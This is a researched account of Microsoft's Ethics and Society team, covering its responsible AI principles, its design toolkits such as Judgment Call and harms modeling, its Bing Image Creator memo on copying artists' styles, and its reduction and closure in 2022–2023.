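# Microsoft's Ethics and Society team: its work, its leaders and its closure in 2023

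## What the Ethics and Society team was and who led it

Ethics and Society was a team inside Microsoft's AI engineering organization that helped product teams apply the company's ethical commitments on AI. It had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023, while hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its own products.

### The principles and the bodies around the team

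Microsoft has six such commitments, which it calls its responsible AI principles. Green and Lim (2021), in *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech*, a case study for the World Economic Forum, date them to 2018 and trace them to an embarrassment two years earlier, when attackers on Twitter provoked a Microsoft chatbot called Tay into posting abuse and the company had to apologize. Arathi Sethumadhavan, who led user research for Ethics and Society, went through the principles in The PolicyViz Podcast's *Episode #185*, an interview from 2020, and suggested questions that a team could ask about its own product. In substance they were:

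- Fairness: does the system treat everyone it affects equitably and avoid stereotypes?
- Reliability and safety: does it perform safely even in the worst case?
- Privacy and security: do its data have protection against misuse and accidental access?
- Inclusiveness: does anything in the design shut out certain groups of people?
- Transparency: can users understand what the system produces?
- Accountability: do its makers take responsibility for how it operates and for its effects on society?

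An engineer can agree with all six principles and still not know what to change in a speech recognizer. Microsoft set up several bodies with different jobs to deal with that problem.

Aether, the oldest, is an internal advisory committee of researchers and other experts. Its founding date is uncertain. *Aether Committee*, a page on the website of Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist who has chaired the committee, says that he and company president Brad Smith founded it in 2016, but also treats 2017 as its first year. UC Today, a trade publication, gives 2017. Perhaps the founders agreed on the committee in 2016 and it started work in 2017, though neither source says this explicitly.

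Aether's early work included a test for what Microsoft calls sensitive uses of AI. Under the criteria that one of its working groups proposed in 2017, a product needs special review if its use or misuse has a significant probability of restricting human rights, seriously injuring someone physically or psychologically, or damaging a person's legal position or access to things like credit, work and housing. Some of these reviews led Microsoft to turn down customers' projects or limit them.

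In 2019 Aether helped create the Office of Responsible AI, which writes and coordinates company-wide rules. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, came to lead it. The office took over the sensitive-use reviews and worked with Aether's experts to write the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that set out what the principles require of Microsoft teams. Aether then focused on advising about new problems. Its experts later studied pre-release versions of GPT-4 and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and gave the product teams guidance months before general release.

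When Microsoft (2021) described the Standard, its requirements were binding on teams building AI systems, but the company expected to spend several years adding methods for meeting them. Ethics and Society helped product teams while those methods were incomplete. In Byford and Young's *The business of AI ethics with Josie Young* (2021), Josie Young, a program manager on the team, explained that the Office of Responsible AI set policy and standards, Aether's academics kept the company aware of trends and possible solutions, and her own team worked with product teams to apply the principles to what they were building. It did so partly with its own tools, including a card game called Judgment Call.

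A former employee described the same job more bluntly in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, published by the technology newsletter Platformer. By this account, people read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and could not see how they applied. The team showed them, and also created rules "in areas where there were none." So writing rules and applying them were less separate in practice than Young's description suggests.

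The team's formal standing was also less secure than its workload might suggest. Green and Lim describe Microsoft's AI governance as a hub with spokes. The hub is made up of Aether, the Office of Responsible AI and RAISE, an engineering group that helped engineers adopt responsible AI tools. The spokes are the Responsible AI Champs, employees in ordinary teams who advise their colleagues. Green and Lim don't include Ethics and Society in the hub or the spokes, although they praise two of its tools, Judgment Call and the community jury. One short article is limited evidence, but it shows that a sympathetic account of the system could leave the team out.

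### How the team began

Mira Lane, who founded the team and led it for most of its existence, studied mathematics and computer science at the University of Waterloo. She had worked as a developer, program manager and designer, and was also a practicing artist. In *Human-Centered Design with Mira Lane*, a February 2019 episode of the TWIML podcast in a series that Microsoft sponsored, she said that she had taken a three-month sabbatical to make art and used it to think about her career. She was uneasy about where technology was going. When she returned, she looked for a role in AI and found that Microsoft's AI and Research group wanted a design manager for a unit that turned research into products.

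Lane took the job on the condition that it include ethics. She thought the company should make responsible innovation a formal practice because new techniques were now moving so quickly from research to market.

In *Role Models in AI*, an interview for the education nonprofit AI4ALL, Halmi gives a slightly different account of how Lane reached the same agreement. Lane had written an internal paper about technology and artists and sent it to several vice presidents. One of them was starting a business group within AI and Research and asked her to run its design team. She accepted on the condition that the job also include an ethics group. Her title at the time of the interview was Director of Design and Ethics in AI for Business, so the ethics work began as part of a design department.

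Members of the team gave different dates for its start. Young, who joined later, tentatively dated its creation to about 2017. Sethumadhavan dated the team "in its current state" to around April 2018, but added that its manager had already been running a similar group concerned with AI and ethics. The two dates are consistent if Lane's first group began in 2017 and was reorganized as Ethics and Society in April 2018.

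### Lane's case for pairing two levels

In the 2019 interview, the host, Sam Charrington, asked Lane where in an organization this kind of work belongs. She said everywhere, admitted that this was a terrible answer, and then gave a more specific one based on her team's dealings with Aether.

In Lane's account, a corporate body decides the company's values and guidelines, and a group inside engineering tries them out on real products and learns where they work and where they do not. When the engineering group runs into problems that nobody at the corporate level had thought of, it takes them back to the corporate body, which can work out a broader principle for the group to apply. Lane wanted this loop to be tight and continuous.

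She thought that either level would fail alone. A corporate body with no link to engineering would risk producing nothing but "PR speak." If an engineering group had no corporate body above it, decisions would be scattered across the company and, taken together, might not be consistent with the company's principles.

The argument is plausible, and the former employee's remark about principles that nobody knew how to apply supports half of it. But Lane was speaking as the head of one of the two levels, called the arrangement an experiment, and did not compare it with a company that had organized the work differently. Her reasoning shows why a company might want people in engineering who translate principles into practice, but not why they have to belong to one central team of specialists serving many product teams. Microsoft later defended the 2023 closure by arguing for specialists inside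 the product teams instead.

Lane said that if the work could not spread, only small pockets of people would ever talk about these matters. She wanted every engineer to ask who would use a product and what might go wrong. At that point she reported little resistance inside Microsoft and said colleagues mostly wanted to know how to do the work.

### Who led what

The team deliberately mixed professions. In Microsoft Design's *Responsible innovation*, its head listed user researchers, designers, engineers, psychologists and ethicists among its staff and argued that all of them design, whatever their job titles. Sethumadhavan put the headcount at about 30 in 2020, and Platformer later gave the same figure for the team's peak size.

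Lane was a Partner Director by early 2019. Josh Lovejoy led design under her by May 2019, when he spoke at a conference on augmented reality. His speaker profile for the conference, AWE's *Josh Lovejoy*, gives his view that designing for people at the margins brings out kinds of innovation that would otherwise stay invisible. He also represented the team in AI Show's *You're Not Solving the Problem You Think You're Solving*, a Microsoft video, alongside Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI for Cognitive Services, a neighboring product group.

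Sethumadhavan ran user research. She has a doctorate in engineering psychology, the study of how people interact with complex systems, and worked on aviation and then medical devices before joining Microsoft. Her researchers interviewed and surveyed the people a product would affect, including people who would never buy it, such as workers whose jobs it might threaten. She said Microsoft expected its engineers and data scientists to think through the benefits and harms of what they were building, but not to do this research themselves, because it takes a different skill.

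Steve Sweetman led customer and strategy planning, according to a profile from Iasa Global, an association of IT architects. A profile on the accounting site CPA.com lists him as a director in the Office of Responsible AI and a member of Aether. Neither profile is dated, so it is unclear which post came first, but his career shows that people could work on both the rules and their application.

In public, these people tended to make the same case for their work, one that was as much commercial as moral. Sethumadhavan said that ethics could be a competitive advantage and need not be a matter of compliance. Lane thought the argument made most sense to colleagues when she talked about a better product, since customers would also want a voice system that recognized women as well as men. Young, who had never written code and had come to the field through research on feminist chatbots, said that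 she sometimes avoided the word "ethics" because it provoked resistance, and talked about quality instead. This was probably good tactics, but it also meant that the team's standing depended on product managers continuing to believe that its work improved what they shipped.

### Where the team sat in the company

Sources put Ethics and Society in different parts of Microsoft. Lane's original job was in AI and Research. By 2020 Sethumadhavan was describing the team as part of the cloud and artificial intelligence business, and the profiles of Lovejoy and Sweetman place it in "Cloud + AI." When it closed, the team belonged to the Cognition group, which researches and builds AI services, according to *Microsoft eliminates its ethics and society unit*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

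These labels do not necessarily conflict, since some probably reflect reorganizations and Cognition may have been a unit within the larger cloud business. Lane said in 2019 that she worked in an engineering group that covered speech, language and vision technologies, which is close to the description of Cognition. Green and Lim also write that Cognition was where Microsoft first included personal goals for responsible AI in employees' performance reviews. If the DeepLearning.AI article is right, the team spent its last months in Cognition, which had once been a model for responsible AI work at the company.

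Every account places the team in engineering. Ethics and Society came under the executives who were building AI products, while the head of the Office of Responsible AI reported to Brad Smith, as she noted in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). Ethics and Society's position kept it close to engineers, as Lane had wanted, but left it vulnerable when those executives came under pressure to move faster.

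### Lane's departure and the last months

Lane left for Google, where she became a senior director on the technology and society team. GeekWire's *Tech Moves* column reported the move on January 17, 2023, about three months after the October cut and seven weeks before the closure. GeekWire reported that she had spent 18 years at Microsoft, with earlier work on Bing, MSN and Teams, but did not say when she left, so she may have gone before or after the October cut. In a farewell post on LinkedIn, she called the team "a vessel for aspiration and standing up for human dignity." *Mira Lane*, a speaker page for Google's I/O developer conference, lists the same Google title.

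No comparable notice gives a date for Lovejoy's departure or confirms that he moved to Google. The profiles that name him as head of design show that he held the post but not when he left it.

No reliable source names a head of the team after Lane. Platformer's report, the most detailed account of the closure, quotes employees without naming them. The only manager it names as dealing directly with the team is John Montgomery, then Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI. He was the executive above Ethics and Society, not its leader. He spoke to its members after the October reorganization and, in March, told those who remained that the company was eliminating their team.

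## How the team turned principles into product decisions

Engineers who wanted a speech recognizer to be fair still had to decide whose voices to record, and how many more errors they could accept for one accent than for another. Lane told TWIML that their training gave them little help. Computer science graduates had not taken an ethics course, she said, and designers had learned to picture an ideal customer. Engineers were used to asking how someone might attack a system, but rarely asked how the system might harm a community.

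Besides working directly with product teams, Ethics and Society published methods that other teams could run for themselves. The Responsible Innovation toolkit launched with three of them: Judgment Call, harms modeling and the community jury.

### Judgment Call

Judgment Call is a card game about a real or imagined product. Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy built it on two existing approaches, value sensitive design and design fiction (*Judgment Call the Game*, 2019). In value sensitive design, designers consider both a product's users and the people who never use it but are affected by it. In design fiction, people invent everyday objects from an imagined world, such as a product catalog, to think through what a technology would do there. Wong and Nguyen, whose *Timelines* (2021) presents a similar exercise using headlines and social media posts, argue that familiar forms like the product review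 help players see a value from a particular person's position.

UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, a short guide for designers, gives the steps:

1. The group picks a product or scenario close to its own work.
2. It lists the people who use the product, the people it affects indirectly and the people it excludes.
3. Each player draws a rating, a stakeholder and an ethical principle, plus one more card that depends on a wild card drawn at the start.
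4. Each player uses the cards to write a review of the product.
5. The players share their reviews and discuss them.

Lane gave the example of voice recognition in a car. A player writing a one-star review as a woman driver would probably complain that she had to yell a lot and the system still did not recognize her. An engineer can respond by counting the women in the training recordings, then testing the system on women speaking at normal volume in a moving car. Lane said the next step was to track the problems that came up and work out how to fix them.

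The game format also makes criticism easier. A junior engineer who draws one star has to write a bad review, without having to accuse a colleague of anything. Lane's group tried to get the same effect at large staff meetings by having people who demonstrated a technology also show its "dark side".

The game's weakness is that players have to guess what other people think. A team with no women on it can write a convincing review that misses what women drivers dislike most, and Microsoft Design warned that the game could not replace proper user research. IoF2020's *Game Rules* adapt the game to smart farming, for three to eight players and 60 to 90 minutes.

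### Harms modeling

Harms modeling is a more systematic search than Judgment Call, which produces complaints one at a time, depending on the cards. According to Microsoft Design, the team wanted a shared list of harms because colleagues could agree to prevent "harm" and later discover that they had meant different things by it. The team compared the exercise to threat modeling, in which security engineers work out where a system is open to attack.

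The list has four categories. A condensed copy of Microsoft's table, posted on GitHub by the user johnmaeda, shows what falls under each:

- **Risk of injury:** physical injury, and emotional or psychological injury, including addiction, identity theft and damage to someone's reputation.
- **Denial of consequential services:** lost opportunities in work, housing, insurance or education, and economic losses such as unfair credit terms or the replacement of skilled workers.
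- **Infringement on human rights:** loss of dignity, liberty or privacy, and environmental damage.
- **Erosion of social and democratic structures:** manipulation, such as misinformation, and wider social damage, such as reinforced stereotypes.

Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* describes the procedure. A product team defines what the product is for and who its stakeholders are. It asks what customers and non-customers value, how they should benefit and how the technology could hurt them. Non-customers can include bystanders and future generations. The team then writes short statements of possible harm, using templates for intended use, unintended use, system error and deliberate misuse. It rates each harm by severity, scale, probability and frequency.

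The example below is a service that copies an actor's voice and reads aloud whatever a customer types. The entries and ratings are hypothetical and not Microsoft's assessment of any product.

| Template | Possible harm | Category | Severity | Scale | Probability | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | If a publisher used the voice for audiobooks, narrators could lose paid work | Denial of consequential services | Medium | Medium | High | High |
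| Unintended use | If a customer tried to use the voice in a political advertisement, the actor could seem to endorse views she rejects | Infringement on human rights | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| System error | If the voice misread a dose when a pharmacy used it for instructions, a patient could take too much medicine | Risk of injury | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Misuse | A campaign worker could fake a speech by an opponent to mislead voters | Erosion of social and democratic structures | High | High | Medium | Low |

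Listing the harms separately is useful because they have different remedies. Better pronunciation tests would protect the patient but do nothing for the narrators. Checking customers before giving them access would make the faked speech less likely. A contract could let the actor rule out political uses.

The ratings are less solid than the table makes them look. Microsoft calls the model qualitative, and the team called the exercise more of an art than a science. Two careful groups could rate the same service differently, and a group with a launch date has a reason to mark probabilities low. The discussion probably matters more than the scores. johnmaeda drafted a prompt for an AI model to fill in the ratings and summarize the result. That would save time, but it is a doubtful use of the table because it would let the product team skip the discussion the exercise was meant to start.

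### The community jury

Judgment Call and harms modeling rely mainly on the imagination of the people building the product. The community jury brings in people the product would affect. It is adapted from the citizens' jury, in which members of the public hear from experts on a question and deliberate.

Microsoft Design recommended choosing jurors who reflect the diversity of the community the technology will serve. It advised organizers to consider age, gender identity, race and ethnicity, as well as introversion, attitudes to privacy, and difficulties with speech, vision or movement. Engineers, designers and project managers attend from the product team, along with any other specialists needed to answer detailed questions. A neutral moderator runs the session, which should last at least 1.5 to 3 hours so that jurors have time to absorb unfamiliar material and work on solutions.

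Jurors hear about the technology directly from its makers, can question them, and deliberate together before giving non-binding advice. The product's decision-makers hear the jurors' objections in person. In a typical focus group, by contrast, participants react to a researcher's questions.

There is little public evidence of how often Microsoft held such juries. *Responsible innovation toolkit*, an entry in the OECD's catalog of tools for trustworthy AI, lists no use cases for the method, but the catalog relies on users to submit examples, so people may have used the method without reporting it. The photograph of a jury in Microsoft's own launch article shows a session in the UK and is credited to Involve.

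### Working alongside product teams

Besides its public toolkit, the team taught and did research inside Microsoft. Lane told TWIML about a two-day workshop that introduced designers to deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Participants wrote some code and acted out a simple neural network with their bodies. The team wanted designers to know enough to argue with an engineer about how a system should behave. Demand was high, so the team repeated the workshop every quarter, and engineers and program managers came too.

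Lane also described work on datasheets, which she compared to nutrition labels. They record how a dataset was collected, what it contains and how people may use it. Published versions were long, so her group started with a minimal set of fields and looked first at how Microsoft collected its data. This work could affect every product that later reused the data.

Most of the team's product work was confidential, but Lane could discuss one case, a device for meeting rooms that recognized who was present and transcribed what they said. As a manager, she liked the idea of an automatic record of action items. Her researchers interviewed people about how it would affect different participants and found that monitoring changed the behavior of women, minorities and junior staff more than that of others. Some people might talk less or feel watched, especially with a manager in the room. Lane said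 this matched well-established research. She did not know whether the changes would make meetings better or worse overall.

The researchers took these findings to the product team and asked how to put privacy first and make people feel able to opt in. No single setting suited every meeting, because a meeting about shipping a product needs names next to the action items, while in a brainstorming session it hardly matters who suggested what. Ethics and Society therefore developed options A to E while the engineers were building, and the product team could choose from or combine them. When Charrington, the interviewer, said his first instinct would have been to hide the device, Lane replied that this would be a mistake.

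Here the team tried to be useful by bringing design options along with its objections before the product was finished. But Lane did not describe the individual options, say how many people her researchers had interviewed, or say which version the product team chose. Her account therefore doesn't show whether the research changed the finished device.

### Custom Neural Voice

The evidence of an effect is stronger for Custom Neural Voice, a Microsoft service that lets customers build a synthetic voice. Josie Young, the team's program manager, worked on it and described its release to Byford and Young's listeners in February 2021. Microsoft had put what she called a gate over the product. Customers had to apply for access and answer questions about what the voice was for. Microsoft then considered whether that purpose was one it thought appropriate.

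The gate lets Microsoft apply a principle to a particular customer and refuse them before they have made any recordings. Otherwise, anyone able to pay could have the technology, and Microsoft would have to find the abuse afterwards. Applicants can lie or change their plans, however, so the gate works best if Microsoft keeps checking after approval. It also does little for the narrators in the illustration above, since an audiobook publisher could be an acceptable customer.

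Young said she had been involved, and that the aim was to consider the possible effects from end to end and to manage or eliminate the bad ones. She did not say that her team had proposed restricting who could use the product, or that the restriction came from any of the three published methods. The Office of Responsible AI was reviewing sensitive uses of AI at the time and could have reached the same decision. Even so, a member of Ethics and Society worked on a product that was released with this restriction in place.

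### How much the methods changed

The most favorable outside assessment of this period is the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), a case study of Microsoft produced with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. In their summary of it, Green and Lim conclude that Microsoft's tools helped to close the "intention-action gap" between wanting to behave ethically and doing so. They already saw results in the privacy of spatial analysis, meaningful consent in a speech product, and the transparency of Custom Neural Voice. They argue that Microsoft might have designed these products less responsibly without such efforts.

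Green and Lim say only that this might be so, and they did not compare the products with similar ones built without the tools. They compared Microsoft's practices with a list of best practices that the Markkula Center had published in 2018, and found that the company had adopted or begun to adopt most of them. This is evidence of what Microsoft was doing, but not of how much harm it prevented. They also credit the company's efforts as a whole, so their findings don't show how much Ethics and Society contributed.

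Ben Byford, who interviewed Young, pointed out that a team may never see the harm its ethical work prevents, but is stuck with the harm if it skips that work. A good year for Ethics and Society would therefore look uneventful, and a skeptical executive could always say that nothing would have gone wrong without the team.

Young answered that it was not difficult to justify her job at Microsoft, because the company had been talking about its principles for some time and its culture had changed under its chief executive, Satya Nadella. But that justification depended on the company's support, which could disappear. The team could have collected better evidence by publishing, even without product names, how many problems each exercise found and how many the product team fixed before launch. It could also have checked later complaints against the original list of harms to see what the exercise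 had missed. Neither would have proved what would have happened otherwise, but both would have given executives more than goodwill on which to judge the work.

In a more critical study, *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) analyzed the design of 27 AI ethics toolkits, including harms modeling and the community jury. Michael Madaio worked at Microsoft Research. The researchers found that the toolkits regularly included instructions to involve affected people but rarely included guidance on how to find or engage with them. The recommended collaborators for harms modeling, for instance, include developers, data scientists, designers and business decision-makers, who are all involved in building the technology, but not the people it might hurt.

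The criticism is a little harsh on the community jury, since Microsoft did give advice about choosing jurors and running the session. It also concerns written instructions, not the work of Ethics and Society itself, which Wong and colleagues did not observe. The team had professional researchers who knew how to recruit and interview people, as they did for the meeting-room device. The finding matters more for what came later, because a product team that downloads the instructions does not get those researchers, and the instructions do not supply their expertise.

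### Advice without a veto

Wong and colleagues also found that many toolkits assume reflection or discussion will lead to better decisions, but don't explain how. An engineer may see a problem and keep quiet because everyone else on the team wants to ship. Or the whole team may agree that there is a problem, but their manager may disagree.

Lane described Ethics and Society's role as making recommendations based on principles and evidence, and asking product teams that disagreed to reply with evidence of their own. She admitted that some teams may not have enjoyed this. The approach was a reasonable way to settle disputes between colleagues, but it gave her staff no power to stop a launch.

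Advice can still work well when the product team has missed something and fixing it also improves the product. It is much weaker when the fix means a delay or fewer customers and the people at risk are not customers, as the team later found with its memo on Bing Image Creator. In such cases an exercise can make sure that managers know about the risk and leave a record that they knew, but it cannot make them act.

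Young had learned in an earlier consulting job how much a proposal's success depends on its audience. She wanted to interview the people whom a data science project would affect, but the client resisted. The client trusted the data scientist, who needed to understand the context of the data, so Young presented the interviews as a way to get that context. She called this a Trojan horse, and it worked only because the data scientist happened to need the same thing she did.

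### What Microsoft has kept

An earlier version of Microsoft's toolkit page presented all three methods (harms modeling, Judgment Call and the community jury) and invited feedback on them. The current page, now about "responsible engineering," includes only harms modeling. It keeps the method's four categories almost word for word, but describes the method as an informal framework. None of the three methods appears in *Tools and practices*, Microsoft's main list of responsible AI resources, which includes impact assessments, security threat modeling and red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults).

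Newer guidance sorts harms differently. *Types of AI harm*, Microsoft's guidance for product designers, has six categories: inaccurate output, incomplete output, biased output, inappropriate and unsafe output, lack of transparency, and overreliance, where users trust the system without checking it. *Identify potential harms*, a Microsoft training unit on generative AI, also includes factual errors and content that encourages illegal behavior, and then has teams rank the harms they find.

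These categories suit a chatbot, and a designer can act on them quickly by adding a source link or a warning. One of them also has more force than anything in the old toolkit, because a product that scores 0 or 1 on preventing overreliance fails the responsible AI review whatever its total score. But most of the new categories focus on faults in the output or the interface, while the team's focused on what happens to people. The narrator who loses work to a synthetic voice doesn't obviously fit any of the new categories, because the voice may be accurate, complete, safe and clearly labeled as AI.

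The older approach survives best in the impact assessment that the second version of the Responsible AI Standard requires. Microsoft (2022) published a guide to it nine months before closing Ethics and Society. Teams have to list direct and indirect stakeholders with the possible benefits and harms for each, then consider intended uses, unsupported uses, system failure and misuse. These four categories correspond closely to the four templates in harms modeling. In the guide's worked example, a system predicts how long surgery patients will stay in the hospital so that staff can allocate beds. The imagined product team realizes that staff could use the predictions to refuse treatment and that insurers could use them to deny claims. The team then reports the system to the Office of Responsible AI as a sensitive use.

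The guide does not credit Ethics and Society, and both documents may have drawn on the same earlier design research. Unlike the team's exercises, the assessment is compulsory, requires a signature, and sends the most serious cases to an office outside the product team.

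## How the team was cut to seven people and then closed

Most of the public record of how Ethics and Society ended comes from one news report. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton published it in Platformer on March 13, 2023, a week after the closure. They had spoken to current and former employees, obtained a recording of a meeting and quoted from an internal memo. The New York Times and Microsoft itself later added to the story. The main steps, with the source for each, were:

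- In 2020 the team had about 30 people, according to Sethumadhavan and Platformer.
- In October 2022 a reorganization reduced it to about seven. Platformer reported the number, and Natasha Crampton of the Office of Responsible AI later confirmed that the final closure affected seven people.
- In January 2023 Nadella told employees in a memo that Microsoft would cut 10,000 jobs by the end of its fiscal third quarter. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft announces plan to lay off 10,000 employees, 5% of workforce* (2023) dates the memo to January 18 and the end of the quarter to March 31.
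- On March 6, 2023 the remaining members learned on a Teams call that Microsoft was eliminating the team. Platformer is the source for the call.
- On May 1, 2023 Crampton gave the company's own account in a blog post.

Most of the team's members moved to other jobs at Microsoft in the October reduction. The company laid off some staff that month, but no source connects those layoffs with Ethics and Society.

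### The recorded meeting

John Montgomery, the executive above the team, met its members after the October reorganization. He used the title of corporate vice president for Azure AI, part of the company's cloud business, on Microsoft's blog in 2019 and 2023.

In the audio that Platformer obtained, Montgomery told the team that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Nadella were putting "very very high" pressure on the organization to get OpenAI's newest models, and the ones that followed, to customers very fast. Platformer reports that Montgomery gave this pressure as the reason for moving much of the team elsewhere.

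One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider. The employee accepted that there were business issues, but said that the team had always cared about how Microsoft affected society, and that the company had done significant harm. Montgomery refused: "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will." He said that the pressures had not changed, and that the staff could probably be thankful they did not have his view of them.

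When people asked about the team's future, he said it would survive. "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving," he said. Product teams would do more of the work, and the central hub would give up some of its responsibilities.

Montgomery gave two explanations in the meeting, speed and a different way of organizing the work. Both could be true, since an executive in a hurry might well prefer specialists who report to a product's own managers and work to its schedule. But a manager could also use the second explanation to make the first easier to accept. The published passages don't settle which mattered more to him. Speed may have, because when the employee asked him to change his mind, he cited the pressures rather than the merits of the new structure.

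The recording is strong evidence of what Montgomery told his staff, but weaker evidence of what Scott and Nadella did. In the quoted passages, he describes their pressure to ship models. He does not say that either of them ordered or knew about the cut to Ethics and Society.

The pressure is easy to believe given the money at stake. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, and by March 2023 it had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, according to Platformer.

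### The closure in March

The people who stayed told Platformer that the team was now too small to easily carry out its ambitious plans. About five months after the reorganization, they joined a call for a "business critical update" from Montgomery and learned that the team would be closed after all.

No recorded explanation of the decision to close the team has become public, and Platformer does not report any reason Montgomery gave on the call. The closure therefore has to be explained separately from the October transfers, and there are at least three possible explanations.

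The pressure to ship may have continued. Team members told Platformer that Microsoft's leaders had lost interest in the team's long-term thinking as they tried to release AI tools faster than their rivals. This is plausible, but it is the view of people who had lost their jobs or colleagues.

The job cuts may also have contributed. Platformer described the closure as part of them, and it fell within Nadella's deadline. But Nadella wrote in his memo that Microsoft would keep hiring in strategic areas while it cut others, and he described AI as the next major wave of computing. A general need to save money explains why managers were looking for jobs to cut, but not why they chose seven people who worked on AI.

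The October transfers may also have made the closure easier to justify. A team of seven could not serve as many products as a team of 30, so an executive could question why the company needed it. If so, the pressure to move quickly contributed indirectly to the closure, even if nobody mentioned it in March.

Some later coverage confused these events. Mackie (2023), in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, wrote that Microsoft eliminated the team largely because of pressure from Nadella and Scott, which applies Montgomery's October explanation to the March decision. Fortune (2023) counted the team among 10,000 employees Microsoft let go in January, and Hein (2023), in *Microsoft Cuts AI Ethics and Society Team as Part of Layoffs*, also put the closure in January. Nadella announced the layoffs that month, but the team did not learn of its closure until seven weeks later.

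Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* reports that Montgomery assured the remaining employees that their jobs were safe. Platformer reports only that he said the team would continue. That did not guarantee any individual's job, although the people listening could reasonably have thought it did.

### The Bing Image Creator memo

In its last year, the team worked on the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft products. The best-documented example is a 2022 memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written prompts.

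The team had tested the tool with prompts containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography. According to the passages in Platformer, the results were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works." The researchers warned that this could hurt artists financially. They thought that few artists had probably agreed to let their work be used as training data, and that many probably did not know how quickly a machine could now produce variations on it.

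The team also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made with DALL-E. It argued that telling users they owned an image was ethically suspect if DALL-E had in effect reproduced an existing work.

Much of the memo was about Microsoft's own interests. The researchers wrote that artists' complaints and bad publicity could damage the company's brand, and that the risk was serious enough to act on before that happened. Lane and her colleagues had long made this kind of commercial case for ethics, but this time Microsoft also had a commercial reason to get to market early.

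According to Platformer, the team's proposed remedies included blocking users from putting living artists' names in prompts and creating a marketplace where a search for an artist's name would show work the artist was selling. The block would have removed the easiest way to copy an artist's style, and the marketplace might have given artists some income from the demand for their styles.

Neither idea would have fully solved the problem. Users can describe a style without naming anyone, and blocking artists' names would also stop artists from experimenting with their own. But the memo's test used the simplest possible prompt, which a block would have stopped.

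Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither proposal and launched the tool in test countries anyway. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI team. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made changes other than the two proposals.

The company's public announcement does little to support its case. *Our commitment to making the new Image Creator from Microsoft Bing fun* (Ben-Zur, 2022) described the limited preview that began on October 20, the month of the reorganization. The precautions it listed were OpenAI's filters against violent, adult and political content, a rule against showing the text of a prompt inside an image, and the possible distortion of faces. None of them would stop someone from copying a painter. The list may have been incomplete, but Microsoft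 had an obvious reason to mention any protection for artists.

### What later versions did about artists' names

Microsoft added Image Creator to Bing's chatbot on March 21, 2023, fifteen days after it closed the team. Microsoft's *Create images with your words* (2023) lists a block on prompts that could produce harmful images and an icon marking each picture as AI-made. It invites users to choose an art style and does not mention artists' names.

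The tool did come to include a weaker form of protection. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access* quotes an early FAQ in which Microsoft said that living artists could report their names to have it limit the images associated with them. The team had wanted to protect every living artist from the start, whereas Microsoft's policy required artists to find out about the tool and request protection, and promised only to limit the images.

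OpenAI adopted something much closer to the memo's proposal in October 2023, a year after the Bing tool first launched. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a refusal that triggers when a user asks for an image in a living artist's style, and a blocklist of living artists' names. OpenAI said it was responding to concerns in the creative community and did not mention Microsoft's team.

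Bing used the same model, but the protection did not work reliably there. Furze (2023), in *Hands on with Bing Image Creator*, tried the new version that month and got an imitation of the work of Kelly McKernan, an American artist who was then suing several image-generator companies. Using the name of another plaintiff in the case also worked. This may be because, according to OpenAI's system card, ChatGPT handles refusals before a prompt reaches the image model, and Bing had its own interface. Microsoft's announcement of the upgrade, *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!*, covers invisible watermarks and content moderation but not artists.

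Microsoft published an example of the kind of prompt the team had wanted to block. In *Experimenting with AI as a creative collaborator*, the illustrator Jon Han asks Bing Image Creator for a picture "in the style of jon han" to see whether it can reproduce his work. Han chose to use his own name, so consent was not an issue, but the example shows that the tool accepted the name of a living artist.

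Microsoft responded more quickly when a large company's brand was involved. In November 2023, it modified the tool after users made realistic Disney film posters starring their dogs, according to Boing Boing's *Microsoft's Bing can't stop people from generating Mickey Mouse* (2023), which drew on the Financial Times. A later update let the tool accept the word "Disney" again, but the pictures had altered logos. Microsoft was evidently able to restrict a name. It told the Financial Times that artists, celebrities and organizations would be able to request limits on images tied to their names and brands.

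That option was still available after Microsoft added newer models. An undated version of Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* says users can choose between DALL-E 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Microsoft's own MAI-Image-2e, and directs living artists to a "Report a Concern" form. Some protection now depends on the model. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update* reports that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said the company's policies prevent images that directly mimic a living artist's work.

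Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026), which covers the company's own technology, lists the copying of protected material as a risk. It describes filters on prompts and images but no specific rule about living artists. None of these documents mentions a marketplace.

### The Bing chatbot and the last months

The team's other late work was about the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023. The main source on this work is *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*, an April 2023 article by Nico Grant and Karen Weise in The New York Times.

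Grant and Weise reported in the Times that ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had written several warnings in 2022 about the technology behind a planned chatbot. The employees feared it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken people's critical thinking and erode the factual basis of modern society. Grant and Weise did not attribute all of them to Ethics and Society, so the warnings are better evidence of concern within the company than of the team's work.

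According to the article, the few members who remained after the reorganization joined daily meetings with the Bing team as it hurried to launch. In December, Montgomery told them by email that their work was still vital and that more teams would need their help. After the launch, they recorded their remaining concerns that users could depend on the chatbot too much, be misled by wrong answers, or mistake it for a human because it called itself "I" and used emojis. Microsoft's later guidance for designers also covers overreliance, though the company does not credit the team for it.

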